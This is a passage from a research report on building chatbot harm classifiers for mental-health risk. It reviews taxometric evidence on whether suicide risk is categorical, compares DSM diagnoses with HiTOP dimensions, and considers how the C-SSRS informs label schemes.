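In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the CCFI. The average CCFI was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Using the narrower band, they classified 76% of the findings as dimensional, 17% as taxonic and 8% as ambiguous.

The data don't support the idea that ordinary personality varies by degree while mental illness is a matter of kind. Findings on mental disorders averaged 0.42 and findings on normal variation 0.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anxiety, mood and personality disorders were all clearly dimensional. Psychotic disorders, the area closest to delusions, averaged below 0.5, but the uncertainty range included 0.5.

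Haslam and colleagues finished their search in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so their evidence doesn't cover emotional reliance on chatbots. Such reliance could resemble attachment styles, which belong to normal personality, an area where the evidence firmly favored dimensions. It could also resemble problem gambling, which is one of the few plausible taxa.

That short list has six psychological entries: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of aggression), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Each needed a taxonic result that a different research group had replicated, and more taxonic findings than dimensional ones. Haslam and colleagues admit that these criteria were lenient. Suicide risk had only one replication, and it would not have qualified if they had counted a dimensional finding on suicidal ideation.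 They also noted that most of the entries involve specific behaviours, such as drinking, gambling or self-harm, and speculated that learning might create categories that biology doesn't.

Older studies had found far more taxa. Among findings made without the CCFI, 58% were taxonic, compared with 17% of those made with it. The change is clearest for schizotypy, a proneness to odd beliefs and perceptions that is close to Meehl's original subject. Of the 33 schizotypy findings that didn't use the index, 29 were taxonic, compared with one of the 11 that did.

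Haslam and colleagues report that, after adjusting for subject area, studies using the index were 4.88 times more likely to reach a dimensional conclusion. This figure is probably a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, since about 42% of the older findings were not taxonic and 4.88 times that would exceed 100%. Either way, a designer who reads that a disorder is "a true category" should check the study's date and method.

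### Groups the method could miss

Haslam and colleagues argue that newer studies don't find dimensions just because their samples are too small to detect rare groups. If a sample contains hardly any members of a taxon, the analysis mostly reflects everyone else. But they reply that taxometric researchers know how large a sample they need, and that results became more dimensional as samples grew. Across studies, larger samples had slightly lower (more dimensional) CCFI values, although the trend was not significant. Their strongest evidence compares patients with the general public. Disorders are much more common among patients, so a hidden taxon should be easier to find there, but the average CCFI was 0.40 in clinical samples and 0.41 in community ones.

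This answers the objection for disorders that are common in clinics, but it is less reassuring for very rare states. Half of the taxometric findings that Haslam and colleagues collected came from samples of fewer than about 965 people. In the study of Claude's logs, about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. If a taxon were that rare, a sample of 965 would include about three members, far below the recommended 50. Sampling from a depression clinic wouldn't necessarily help, because the clinic doesn't select for the few patients who are about to attempt suicide.

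The standard test also distinguishes only between a continuum and two groups. It can't confirm that people fall into three or four natural groups, so it can't support treating "low", "medium" and "high" risk as real categories. Even if the result is taxonic, people within each group may still differ in degree.

Other statistical models allow more complicated structures. Factor mixture models allow groups whose members also differ by degree, and grade-of-membership models let one person belong partly to several classes. Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) review several such models in *Kinds versus continua* and conclude that kinds and continua can be combined and are not the only options.

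Network models treat symptoms as causes of one another rather than as effects of a hidden variable. Sleeplessness might make someone more suspicious, for example, and suspicion might keep them awake. If these links are weak, the person gets better and worse gradually, but if they are strong, one bad week could tip the person into a state that sustains itself. Borsboom and colleagues point out that in such models the same problem can be continuous for some people and categorical for others. A study that measures many people once can't detect this, so they recommend following individuals over time and running experiments.

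### Suicide risk

The main evidence for a suicide-risk taxon comes from the US military. *A Taxometric Study of Suicide Risk* (Holm-Denoma and Witte, 2015) analysed data on 1,773 people, 77% of them men and most on active duty. Its six indicators were the number of past attempts, the lethality of the most serious attempt, the strongest wish to die the person had ever had, current suicidal thoughts, current planning and insomnia. The CCFI was 0.85 for MAMBAC and 0.77 for MAXEIG, well above either ambiguous band. About 36% of the sample fell into the high-risk group.

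Members of that group also scored, on average, 1.5 standard deviations higher on hopelessness, feeling like a burden and suicidal desire. But suicidal desire was already one of the indicators, so the gap on that measure isn't independent confirmation.

The data behind this result came from 16 separate studies, which many participants had joined because of suicidal thoughts or attempts, according to the Military Suicide Research Consortium's *A Taxometric Investigation of Suicide*. This calls for caution, because pooling people from different sources can create a category that doesn't exist in the population. If a researcher combined 500 patients from a crisis ward with 500 office workers, the data would probably show two groups even if risk in the whole population were continuous. Haslam and colleagues looked for such an effect across the literature and found no significant one, so pooling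 may have influenced this result, but that possibility doesn't refute it.

The choice of indicators may matter more. Someone who has never attempted suicide must score zero for both the number of attempts and the lethality of the worst one. These two indicators therefore split people at the same point, whatever the structure of the underlying risk. The simulated data match each indicator's distribution and the correlations between indicators, but may not reproduce this exact overlap in zero scores.

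*Further evidence that suicide risk is categorical* (Rufino, Ellis and colleagues, 2018) replicated the finding in 2,385 psychiatric inpatients who answered questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour on admission. The CCFI was 0.80 for MAMBAC, 0.71 for MAXEIG and an ambiguous 0.52 for L-Mode. All the patients were severely ill, so the analysis had not simply separated the sick from the well. The two groups also differed more on measures of suicide risk than on hopelessness or depression. This is the best support for the taxon, because we wouldn't expect it if the groups differed only in general distress.

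The Military Suicide Research Consortium's summary of the military work, *Individuals at high risk for suicide are categorically distinct*, suggests that short assessments could accurately sort people into high and low risk, if more studies replicate the findings. Such a test would suit a yes-or-no classifier well. But the consortium also asks researchers to find out whether people in the high-risk group are more likely to attempt suicide later. Without that evidence, "high-risk" describes how people answered a questionnaire, and nobody knows how well it predicts later attempts.

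#### Thoughts and actions

Studies that measured only suicidal thoughts have instead suggested a difference of degree. An analysis of 334 depressed adolescents in treatment found that their suicidal ideation was dimensional. *Reexamining the latent structure of suicidal thoughts using taxometric analysis* (Siddaway, Holm-Denoma and colleagues, 2021) found the same in two large samples. Holm-Denoma, Witte and Ruscio worked on both this paper and the military study. When the 2021 team combined the existing research, the overall result was ambiguous, and they judged it too early for firm conclusions.

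They suggested that thinking about suicide and acting on those thoughts might have different structures. Many theories of suicide already separate the two, because most people who consider suicide never attempt it, and the thoughts and the attempt may have different causes. A person's wish to die could grow gradually, while the move to action could involve an abrupt change.

Even counting the earlier results is difficult. One recent review of the evidence lists a 2015 taxometric study of self-injury as a dimensional finding, while another lists it as a categorical one. Each review is the opening section of one of the two newest studies, both from 2026.

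In *Persistently ambiguous*, Carvalho, Machado and colleagues (2026) recruited Brazilian adults through social media. One sample began with 2,014 respondents, but the team removed almost three-quarters of them because they scored zero on both screening questions. The remaining 547 people's answers to the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation gave three indicators: wish for death, preparation and active desire. Another 989 people answered a five-item scale, and the team kept the three items that separated high and low scorers well enough: closeness to an attempt, distress and interference with daily life.

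The average CCFI was 0.46 for the Beck scale and 0.45 for the shorter one, but these averages hide differences between procedures that were consistent across both samples. MAMBAC's values were on the taxonic side, at 0.58 and 0.59, while MAXEIG's (0.36 in both samples) and L-Mode's (0.44 and 0.39) were on the dimensional side. Carvalho and colleagues think the parts of suicidal ideation may have different structures, with the frequency of the thoughts varying by degree and active desire or preparation appearing more abruptly.

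#### A difference between men and women

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in the latent structure of suicide risk*, used the records of 1,052 outpatients with mood disorders at a hospital in Seoul. They tested suicidal thoughts and actions separately. They also analysed men and women separately, because the earlier dimensional findings came from samples that were more than 70% female, whereas the military sample was mostly male.

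The indicators for thoughts were how long the worst recent suicidal thoughts lasted, how often the patient was having such thoughts now, and the patient's agreement that their death would be a relief to others. The indicators for action were current planning, the number of past attempts, and whether anything had held the patient back from acting. Two of these indicators came from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a clinical instrument that grades suicidal thoughts and records suicidal behaviour.

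Among the 668 women, the indicators for both thoughts and action were dimensional, with average CCFI values of 0.31 and 0.38. Among the 384 men, the thought indicators were ambiguous at 0.49, but the action indicators reached 0.60, which Park and colleagues interpret as a taxon. The women's results stayed dimensional when the team analyzed a smaller group of women matched to the men by age and number.

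The evidence for a taxon among the men is weak. Only MAMBAC (0.70) and MAXEIG (0.66) favoured one, while L-Mode gave 0.45. The estimated high-risk group included 63% of the men, although only 47% had ever attempted suicide. A hospital that reserved its most intensive care for this group would have to give it to nearly two in three of these patients. Park and colleagues suggest that men may move from thoughts to action more abruptly, but they describe this as speculation because they measured each patient only once.

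The next table shows how much these results depend on the ambiguous band. The averages for the military and inpatient samples come from the separate procedure scores above.

| Study and sample | What the indicators covered | Average CCFI | Ambiguous from 0.45 to 0.55 | Ambiguous from 0.40 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm-Denoma and Witte, mostly military | Thoughts, action, insomnia | 0.81 | Categorical | Categorical |
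| Rufino and colleagues, inpatients | Thoughts and action | 0.68 | Categorical | Categorical |
| Carvalho and colleagues, Beck scale | Thoughts and preparation | 0.46 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Carvalho and colleagues, shorter scale | Thoughts and closeness to an attempt | 0.45 | On the line | Ambiguous |
| Park and colleagues, men | Thoughts | 0.49 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Park and colleagues, men | Action | 0.60 | Categorical | On the line |
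| Park and colleagues, women | Thoughts | 0.31 | Dimensional | Dimensional |
| Park and colleagues, women | Action | 0.38 | Dimensional | Dimensional |

Park and colleagues used the narrower band and Carvalho and colleagues the wider one. If they had swapped bands, the men's taxon would have been a borderline result. The CCFI profile results depend even more on the choice of band. The men's action indicators scored 0.58 by that method, which is ambiguous on the wider band. The two Brazilian samples scored 0.57 and 0.43, so on the narrower band suicidal ideation would have appeared categorical on one questionnaire and dimensional on the other.

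Suicidal thoughts seem to be more a matter of degree than of kind, since no analysis limited to thoughts clearly favoured a distinct category. The evidence is divided when analyses also include planning and attempts. People who are prepared to act may form a distinct group, or the apparent group may partly result from including past attempts, which either happened or didn't.

### From people to messages

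All these studies classify people, whereas a harm classifier labels text. Even if high-risk people form a taxon, their messages may not. For example, someone in the high-risk group may spend most of an evening asking a chatbot about recipes. Messages could also divide fairly neatly into those that mention a plan and those that don't, even if the people who wrote them differ only by degree.

Participants in a taxometric study also all answer the same questionnaire, so a patient who scores zero for planning has denied having a plan. A classifier has only the user's messages, and if they don't mention a plan, the user may have none or may not have disclosed it.

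Taxometric analysis of the classifier's own scores would be hard to trust. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels tends to push its scores towards 0 and 1, which can produce two peaks even if users differ only in degree. If one model rates every indicator, a halo effect could also raise the correlations within each group, possibly above the recommended limit of 0.30.

Even if researchers established a taxon, the evidence about any one person would still come in degrees. Taxometric researchers recommend that an indicator separate the two groups' averages by at least 1.25 standard deviations. At that minimum, if both groups have bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a cutoff halfway between the averages would misclassify about 27% of each group. Combining three such indicators, unrelated within each group, would reduce the error to about 14%. A sensible classifier for a real category would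 therefore report a probability of membership, which is a continuous score. That score would measure confidence that a person belongs to the category, not severity. In the military sample, 36% of people were in the high-risk group, so someone would still have to decide whom to call first.

If risk is a dimension, a service still has to choose a threshold for showing a crisis banner. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, a taxometric study of traits such as lack of guilt and empathy, explains that researchers can look for the boundary of a true category, but have to justify a cutoff on a continuum using something outside the scale. For a crisis banner, that could be the harm from missing someone in danger compared with the harm from interrupting someone who isn't.

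Whether a difference is one of kind or degree also affects what a builder should focus on. Ruscio and colleagues note that a test that sorts people into two groups can use relatively few questions, chosen to work best near the boundary, while one that places people along a continuum needs more questions, spread over the whole range. By the same logic, a yes-or-no classifier mostly needs borderline training examples, and a classifier that grades severity needs good examples at every level.

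Haslam and colleagues strongly favour dimensional diagnosis, but they say that latent structure should not be the only basis for choosing between categories and dimensions. For suicide risk, the disagreement between studies is a reason to record signs of planning and past attempts separately from the strength of suicidal thoughts. If the two turn out to have different structures, a classifier that merged them into one score would lose the information needed to tell them apart.

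## Deciding whether to borrow psychiatry's diagnoses or its dimensions

A classifier that records suicidal thoughts, suicidal planning and delusions separately needs a list of things to score. Psychiatry has two kinds of list. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) defines disorders that a patient either has or doesn't have. Dimensional systems describe the same patient with a profile of scores. The dimensional system that comes up most often in this debate is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which researchers derived from data on which symptoms occur together.

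Diagnoses make poor labels for messages, although they are the obvious thing to borrow because clinicians, researchers and insurers all use them. Even in the clinic, psychiatrists have trouble using some of them.

### One label, very different patients

The DSM's criteria for major depression require at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, which allows 227 combinations of symptoms. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* (Argyriou, Prestigiacomo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 1,500 patients with the diagnosis met the criteria in 170 different ways.

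Two patients diagnosed with depression may share only one diagnostic criterion. Suppose one has low mood, insomnia, weight loss, agitation and poor concentration. The other has lost interest in everything, sleeps all day, and suffers from fatigue, guilt and thoughts of death. Both meet the sleep criterion, but in opposite ways. A classifier that labelled both "depression" would hide that only the second is thinking about death.

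Diagnoses also overlap. Major depression and generalized anxiety disorder share four criteria, including fatigue and poor sleep, and Argyriou and colleagues report that between 46% and 75% of cases occur together. A multi-label classifier could report both disorders, but the two scores would partly count the same symptoms twice.

The requirement of five symptoms has little science behind it. In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recalls how Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the 1980 edition, explained the number: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much."

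### How often two clinicians agree

Before the fifth edition (DSM-5) came out in 2013, the association tested its criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports their agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

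κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30% of patients. They would agree on 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, of patients by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Even with 70% agreement, the second clinician would confirm only half of the first one's depression diagnoses.

The real figure for major depression was 0.28. These are some of the results for adults, pooled where more than one centre tested a diagnosis:

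| Diagnosis | Kappa | The trials' own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | Good |
| Major depression | 0.28 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (a proposed diagnosis) | 0.00 | Unacceptable |

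The pooled figures hide large differences between centres. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at one and 0.27 at another, although both used the same criteria.

Categories aren't the only reason for low agreement. The field trials took patients as they came, including those with several disorders or unclear symptoms. Trials of the previous edition had used carefully selected patients and structured interviews, and two clinicians often rated the same videotape. The interview itself matters a lot. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports that when a computer guided the interviewer through fixed questions, kappa reached 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalized anxiety, though in a sample of only 60 people.

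A classifier applies the same instructions to every text, so it might well score high on consistency even with diagnostic labels, but it could still be consistently wrong. The field-trial researchers give the example of fever, which doctors can measure reliably but doesn't indicate a specific disease.

### What happens when the same answers are graded

A fairer test of categories keeps the raw data the same and changes only the form of the result. *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* (Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger, 2022) describes such a test, in which parents of 288 children rated nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3, then rated them again one to two weeks later.

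When the researchers added up the ratings, the two totals had an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. When they turned each rating into a yes or no before adding them up, the correlation fell to 0.74. When they turned the symptoms into a diagnosis, kappa was 0.44, and only 34.6% of the children who met the criteria the first time met them the second time (9 of 26, inferred from the published percentages).

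Lahey and colleagues caution that kappa and the intraclass correlation aren't directly comparable, so the fall from 0.83 to 0.74 is the cleaner result. The diagnosis is unstable because a child with exactly five symptoms loses it if one rating drops from 2 to 1, while the total, which can reach 27, falls by one point.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Reliability and Validity of Discrete and Continuous Measures of Psychopathology* (Markon, Chmielewski and Miller, 2011), which pooled 58 studies with 59,575 participants. It estimated that continuous measures are 15% more reliable than discrete ones and 37% more valid, where validity is how strongly a measure correlates with the things it should be related to. A 37% increase would raise a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.41. The sample needed to detect a correlation is roughly inversely proportional to the correlation's square, so a researcher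 would need about 53% as many people (1/1.37²).

Simple arithmetic gives a gain of about this size. Splitting a bell-shaped score into its top quarter and the rest reduces its correlation with another such score to about 73% of what it was, so going back to the full score raises the correlation by about 36%.

A classifier gets this benefit only if its scores reflect degree, as the parents' ratings did. There is no reason to expect the same improvement from a confidence score.

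### From symptoms up to a general factor

If graded scores are better, a builder still has to decide what to grade. The researchers behind HiTOP, who formed a consortium in 2015, let the data decide. They looked at which problems tend to occur in the same people and grouped those problems at five levels:

- narrow symptoms and traits, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, of which there are more than 100
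- syndromes, such as generalized anxiety, made up of symptoms that occur together
- subfactors, such as fear and distress, made up of similar syndromes
- six spectra: internalizing (depression, anxiety and related problems), thought disorder, detachment, somatoform problems (bodily complaints), and disinhibited and antagonistic externalizing
- a general factor, often called p, for what most kinds of mental disorder have in common

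The statistical tool is factor analysis, which explains correlations between problems by supposing that they share a smaller number of underlying dimensions. For a single dimension F, the score on problem j is:

xⱼ = λⱼF + eⱼ

Here λⱼ, the loading, is the strength of the link between the problem and the dimension, and eⱼ is whatever is specific to that problem. If all the scores are standardised, two problems that share only this dimension should have a correlation equal to the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 for depression and 0.7 for generalized anxiety would give a correlation of 0.56. HiTOP treats this overlap as the evidence for the dimension, whereas the DSM counts two disorders in a patient who has both problems and leaves their co-occurrence to be explained. According to *Multidimensional transdiagnostic inventory of psychopathology*, early studies of this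 kind found two broad dimensions, internalizing and externalizing, and more appeared as researchers added psychotic experiences, mania and paranoia.

The US National Institute of Mental Health set up the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which are also dimensional, in 2009. RDoC instead begins with functions such as responding to threats, seeking rewards and controlling attention, each with a brain circuit that carries it out. Researchers then study how these functions vary across the whole population, using brain measurements, behaviour and people's own reports. RDoC is a research framework and does not provide diagnoses.

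RDoC is of little use to someone building a classifier that sees only text, because it relies heavily on measures such as brain scans and reaction times. HiTOP is a better fit because it describes symptoms and behaviour, which people do write about. For example, a user may write that nothing is enjoyable any more.

### One client, described twice

Argyriou and colleagues begin with a 35-year-old client who comes to a clinic with worsening low mood, anxiety and fatigue. With some invented details added, a clinician might record either of these:

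| DSM diagnosis | HiTOP profile (percentile in the population) |
|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder, moderate | Internalizing 94, including distress 96 and fear 60 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | Detachment 78, disinhibition 40, thought disorder 30 |
| | Narrow symptoms: lethargy 98, anxiousness 95, irritability 91, insomnia 85 |

The diagnoses are quicker to read, and they would tell another clinician roughly what to expect. The profile shows that lethargy is the client's worst problem, that fear is close to average, and that the client is somewhat withdrawn from other people. Argyriou and colleagues suggest that this detail could guide treatment. Someone whose depression consists largely of lethargy and irritability might do better with a therapy built around activity, and someone who is very detached might do better with one that works on relationships.

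The two descriptions also respond differently to small changes. If the client had only the five symptoms of depression required for the first diagnosis, and insomnia was one of them, a month of good sleep would have ruled out the diagnosis. The profile would have shown less insomnia and slightly less distress.

### How well the structure holds up

HiTOP's creators first assembled the model by piecing together published findings. Ringwald, Forbes and Wright tested it more directly in *Meta-analysis of structural evidence for the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) model* (2021). They pooled correlations between 23 DSM diagnoses from 35 studies with 120,596 participants, then extracted one to five factors. The five-factor version closely resembled HiTOP's spectra: internalizing, detachment, thought disorder, antagonism and disinhibition.

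The fit was good but missed two of the three usual benchmarks. The comparative fit index was 0.92, below the minimum of 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation was 0.07, above the maximum of 0.06. A third measure was 0.03, well under its limit of 0.08. Almost every diagnosis fit where HiTOP places it, although avoidant personality disorder belonged more to internalizing than to detachment.

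Ringwald and colleagues had to remove bipolar disorder and dependent personality disorder to get that result. With both included, they could extract only four factors, and the fit was poor. The structure is therefore least certain for two of the problems that matter most to a harm classifier. Mania is one of the states that OpenAI looks for in ChatGPT conversations, and dependent personality disorder is probably the closest existing diagnosis to over-reliance on a chatbot.

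The study also couldn't properly test the levels below the spectra, because it analyzed diagnoses and some subfactors had only one diagnosis or none. Factor analysis, like the principal component analysis of chatbot replies, produces dimensions from any data, so the evidence that mental disorders differ by degree has to come from other research, mainly the taxometric studies.

*Beyond DSM Categories* (2026) raises a related objection. It accepts that diagnoses are not biological entities but argues that psychiatrists have been too quick to treat any replicable statistical pattern as if it were a disease. This is a serious problem for researchers looking for causes. It matters much less to someone building a classifier, who only needs to know which signs to score separately and which are nearly redundant.

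### The case against switching

The biggest weakness in the case for HiTOP is that nobody has shown that it helps patients. Farías Venegas, Varela Espinoza and colleagues, in *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* (2025), found no conclusive evidence that using it in clinics improves outcomes. Argyriou and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about HiTOP, describe the evidence on using it to choose treatments as preliminary. In *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (2025), McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, who include prominent researchers from both HiTOP and RDoC, conclude that none of the alternatives is yet fit for purpose.

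Diagnoses don't do well by this standard either. Argyriou and colleagues note that established treatments for a given disorder differ little in average effectiveness, so a clinician who knows the diagnosis often still can't tell which to choose. Direct comparisons are missing, and *Transdiagnostic approaches to child and adolescent mental health*, a 2026 editorial, calls for trials that compare dimensional assessment with categorical diagnosis in ordinary clinics. It also notes that a continuous scale can make it harder to tell a problem that needs help from normal variation for someone's age, a difficulty that would affect any service with teenage users.

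A second objection is that health systems in much of the world pay for care according to codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD), so a clinician who submitted a profile of percentiles wouldn't get paid. HiTOP's supporters have responded with a crosswalk, a tool that matches its dimensions to ICD codes, so that clinicians can use the dimensions and still bill for care. A chatbot company doesn't bill anyone for crisis banners, so it has much less reason to start with diagnoses.

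#### A test in which neither system did well

Wild and Cutler's study of American adolescents, *Modeling psychopathology in high-dimensional vector space* (2025), looks like a more direct blow to dimensions. Parents had answered 119 questions about their child's behaviour, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The analysis covered 5,955 adolescents with complete data for four years. Wild and Cutler treated each adolescent's answers, together with age, gender and race, as a point in a space with one axis per item, and measured the straight-line distance between points:

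d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

Here a and b are two adolescents, and each term compares them on one item. Two adolescents with identical answers and backgrounds would be at distance 0. If a classification groups similar people well, distances between people in the same group should be clearly shorter than distances between people in different groups.

Average distances were barely shorter within groups than between them. For DSM disorders, the average was 8.5 within groups and 8.8 between them. For the HiTOP-style dimensions, it was 8.7 within and 8.9 between. By this measure, the dimensions separated people slightly worse than the diagnoses did.

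But to make the comparison, Wild and Cutler had to turn the dimensions into groups. They placed an adolescent in a dimension's group if they scored at least 65 on it, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. This put someone who scored 66 in the same group as someone who scored 85, and left out someone who scored 64. They formed the DSM groups by applying the same cutoff to other scales of the same questionnaire. The study thus compared two sets of categories, so it provides little evidence about how continuous scores would perform.

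The choice of dimensions also put HiTOP at a disadvantage. There were only five, and one was the total number of problems, which includes the problems the other four measure. The group based on that total would overlap heavily with every other group, which would shrink the distances between groups. Wild and Cutler acknowledge that a richer set of dimensions might do better. A fairer test would keep the scores continuous and check whether two adolescents with similar profiles gave more similar answers than two with the same diagnosis.

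Part of the objection still holds. Two people with the same high score on a broad scale such as internalizing may have different symptoms, just as two people with the same diagnosis may. Wild and Cutler propose keeping every answer and locating each person by all of them. They found that distance from the average adolescent correlated at 0.74 with the total number of symptoms, so their measure tracks severity, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both figures come from the same answers.

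### What the next DSM will do

The psychiatrists who write the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, have decided to keep diagnoses and add dimensions around them. In January 2026, a committee published five papers on the manual's future. According to the association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), an assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses with different levels of specificity and severity, and "transdiagnostic" features, symptoms that occur across many conditions.

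Clinicians would record degree by rating the severity of a diagnosis and by noting problems such as anxiety even when these don't amount to a separate disorder. In the committee's example, a patient has prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder, each rated for severity, with transdiagnostic anxiety noted separately. A clinician with little information could stop at a broad category such as psychosis.

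DSM-5 had already moved partly in this direction. It grades alcohol use disorder as mild, moderate or severe by counting symptoms, and it includes questionnaires on symptoms that cut across disorders. But it put those questionnaires in a section at the back, where many readers took them as optional.

The committee accepts that many symptoms vary by degree, but keeps categories because clinicians must choose from a limited set of actions. This supports using categories to decide what to do, such as whether to show a crisis banner, but not necessarily to represent the evidence behind that decision.

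Aftab thinks the committee's idea of a dimension is underdeveloped, and borrows a distinction between three meanings of the word. In the loosest sense, a dimension is anything that can be counted or added up, such as the number of depressive symptoms. In a stricter sense, the items must also correlate as if they reflected one thing. In the strictest sense, that thing must also be distinguishable from related ones, as distress is from fear in HiTOP. The DSM mostly uses the first sense. Aftab would like HiTOP to be included in the manual's appendix.

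Psychiatric Times' *Categories vs Dimensions* (2026) disputes the view of HiTOP's supporters that dimensions are the solution. It argues that the DSM's real weakness is poor science, and that some disorders may be diseases while others are dimensions.

The plans may still change. The next DSM will be an online "living document" with no strict timetable, according to WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*. If a builder used today's diagnoses as labels, later changes to their definitions could leave the training data out of date.

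### What a classifier can borrow

HiTOP's lowest level is the most useful part to borrow. It consists of narrow symptoms, each with its own graded score, and any number of them can be present at once. For the user who hopes most nights not to wake up, a classifier could record a clear wish to be dead and no stated plan. It has no basis for scoring appetite or concentration, let alone for diagnosing major depression.

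The higher levels are riskier to borrow because averaging can hide a severe symptom. Suppose an internalizing score were the plain average of 20 symptoms, each rated from 0 to 3. If a user went from no suicidal thoughts to the most severe kind and nothing else changed, the score would rise by only 0.15. Decisions about one user should therefore depend on the narrow scores.

Much of what makes clinical scales trustworthy doesn't transfer to classifiers. A score of 65 on the questionnaires in these studies means "1.5 standard deviations above average" because researchers have collected norms for them. A classifier's score of 0.65 has no such meaning until someone establishes it. HiTOP's structure also comes largely from interviews and questionnaires, and symptoms that occur together in people's answers may not occur together in what they type to a chatbot.

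If a patient says "I can't do this any more", a clinician can also ask whether "this" is a job, a marriage or being alive. A classifier can only infer the answer from the finished message, though the chatbot itself could ask.

Diagnoses also depend on a person's history. A diagnosis of major depression requires symptoms that have lasted at least two weeks, and a clinician has to rule out other causes, such as a drug or a past episode of mania that would point to bipolar disorder. A single conversation rarely contains this information. It is also weak evidence for dimensions such as anxiousness, because a person's usual level of anxiousness is a trait and one frightened message reveals little about it. A classifier's scores are therefore better read as descriptions of what a user has expressed in a particular stretch of text than as diagnoses or measures of traits.

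## Writing the label scheme and rating examples

Raters need written instructions for choosing each label. Most schemes for suicide risk draw on the Columbia scale (C-SSRS), whose questions clinicians and helpline operators ask people directly. The scale contains both ranks and categories, and turning it into a single set of labels loses much of that structure.

### Ranks and categories in the C-SSRS

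The full scale has four parts:

- the severity of suicidal thoughts, in five ranked types: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts that include a method, thoughts with some intent to act, and thoughts with intent and a specific plan
- the intensity of the worst thoughts, from five questions that each have five ranked answers, on how often the thoughts come, how long they last, how controllable they are, what holds the person back and what the reasons for them are
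- suicidal behaviour, recorded as kinds: actual attempts, attempts that someone or something interrupted, attempts that the person broke off, and preparations
- the medical harm from any actual attempt, on a ranked scale

The message from the user who hopes most nights not to wake up would score 1 out of 5 for severity. It is at level 2 on the four-level scale that Krishnan and colleagues based on the C-SSRS, because the lowest level on that scale is for texts with no sign of personal risk.

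The label scheme has to record suicidal behaviour separately from its ranking of suicidal thoughts. Someone who attempted suicide last month may have no suicidal thoughts today, while someone with a detailed plan may never have acted on it. An interrupted attempt also can't simply be ranked below an actual one, since the person may have been just as determined.

The first meta-analysis of how well the C-SSRS predicts suicide attempts, published in 2026, combined 27 follow-up studies, many of them from psychiatric emergency services, and reported odds ratios. The odds of an attempt are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 3 means one group's odds are three times another's.

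| What the scale recorded at the start | Studies | Odds ratio for a later non-fatal attempt (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any past suicidal behaviour | 8 | 3.14 (1.86 to 5.31) |
| A past attempt | 13 | 2.78 (1.82 to 4.24) |
| Any suicidal thoughts | 4 | 3.20 (1.27 to 8.06) |
| Severity of thoughts, per point | 17 | 1.46 (1.29 to 1.65) |
| Intensity of thoughts, per point | 10 | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.18) |

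Both the ranked and the categorical parts predict later attempts, which is a good reason to keep both. The meta-analysis identifies past behaviour as the strongest predictor, but the rows aren't directly comparable because past behaviour is either present or absent, while severity runs from 1 to 5. Over that four-point range, a ratio of 1.46 per point compounds to about 4.5 (1.46⁴). This calculation assumes every step up the ranking raises risk by the same proportion, which nobody has established. When the researchers tested the five types of thought separately, the results for thoughts with a method and those with some intent weren't statistically significant, probably because few studies had reported them.

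These odds ratios are too small to predict what will happen to any one person. If 5% of people with no past suicidal behaviour go on to make an attempt, an odds ratio of 3.14 means that about 14% of people with past suicidal behaviour will, so most of them will not make another attempt. The results also varied greatly between studies, and only two studies looked at deaths. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish review that found no questionnaire of this type accurate enough to use on its own.

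A low score can also mean that the person didn't disclose suicidal thoughts. *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of patients who died by suicide and weren't in psychiatric treatment. Of those whom a general practitioner had asked about suicidal thoughts, 80% had denied having any.

### What different schemes keep and lose

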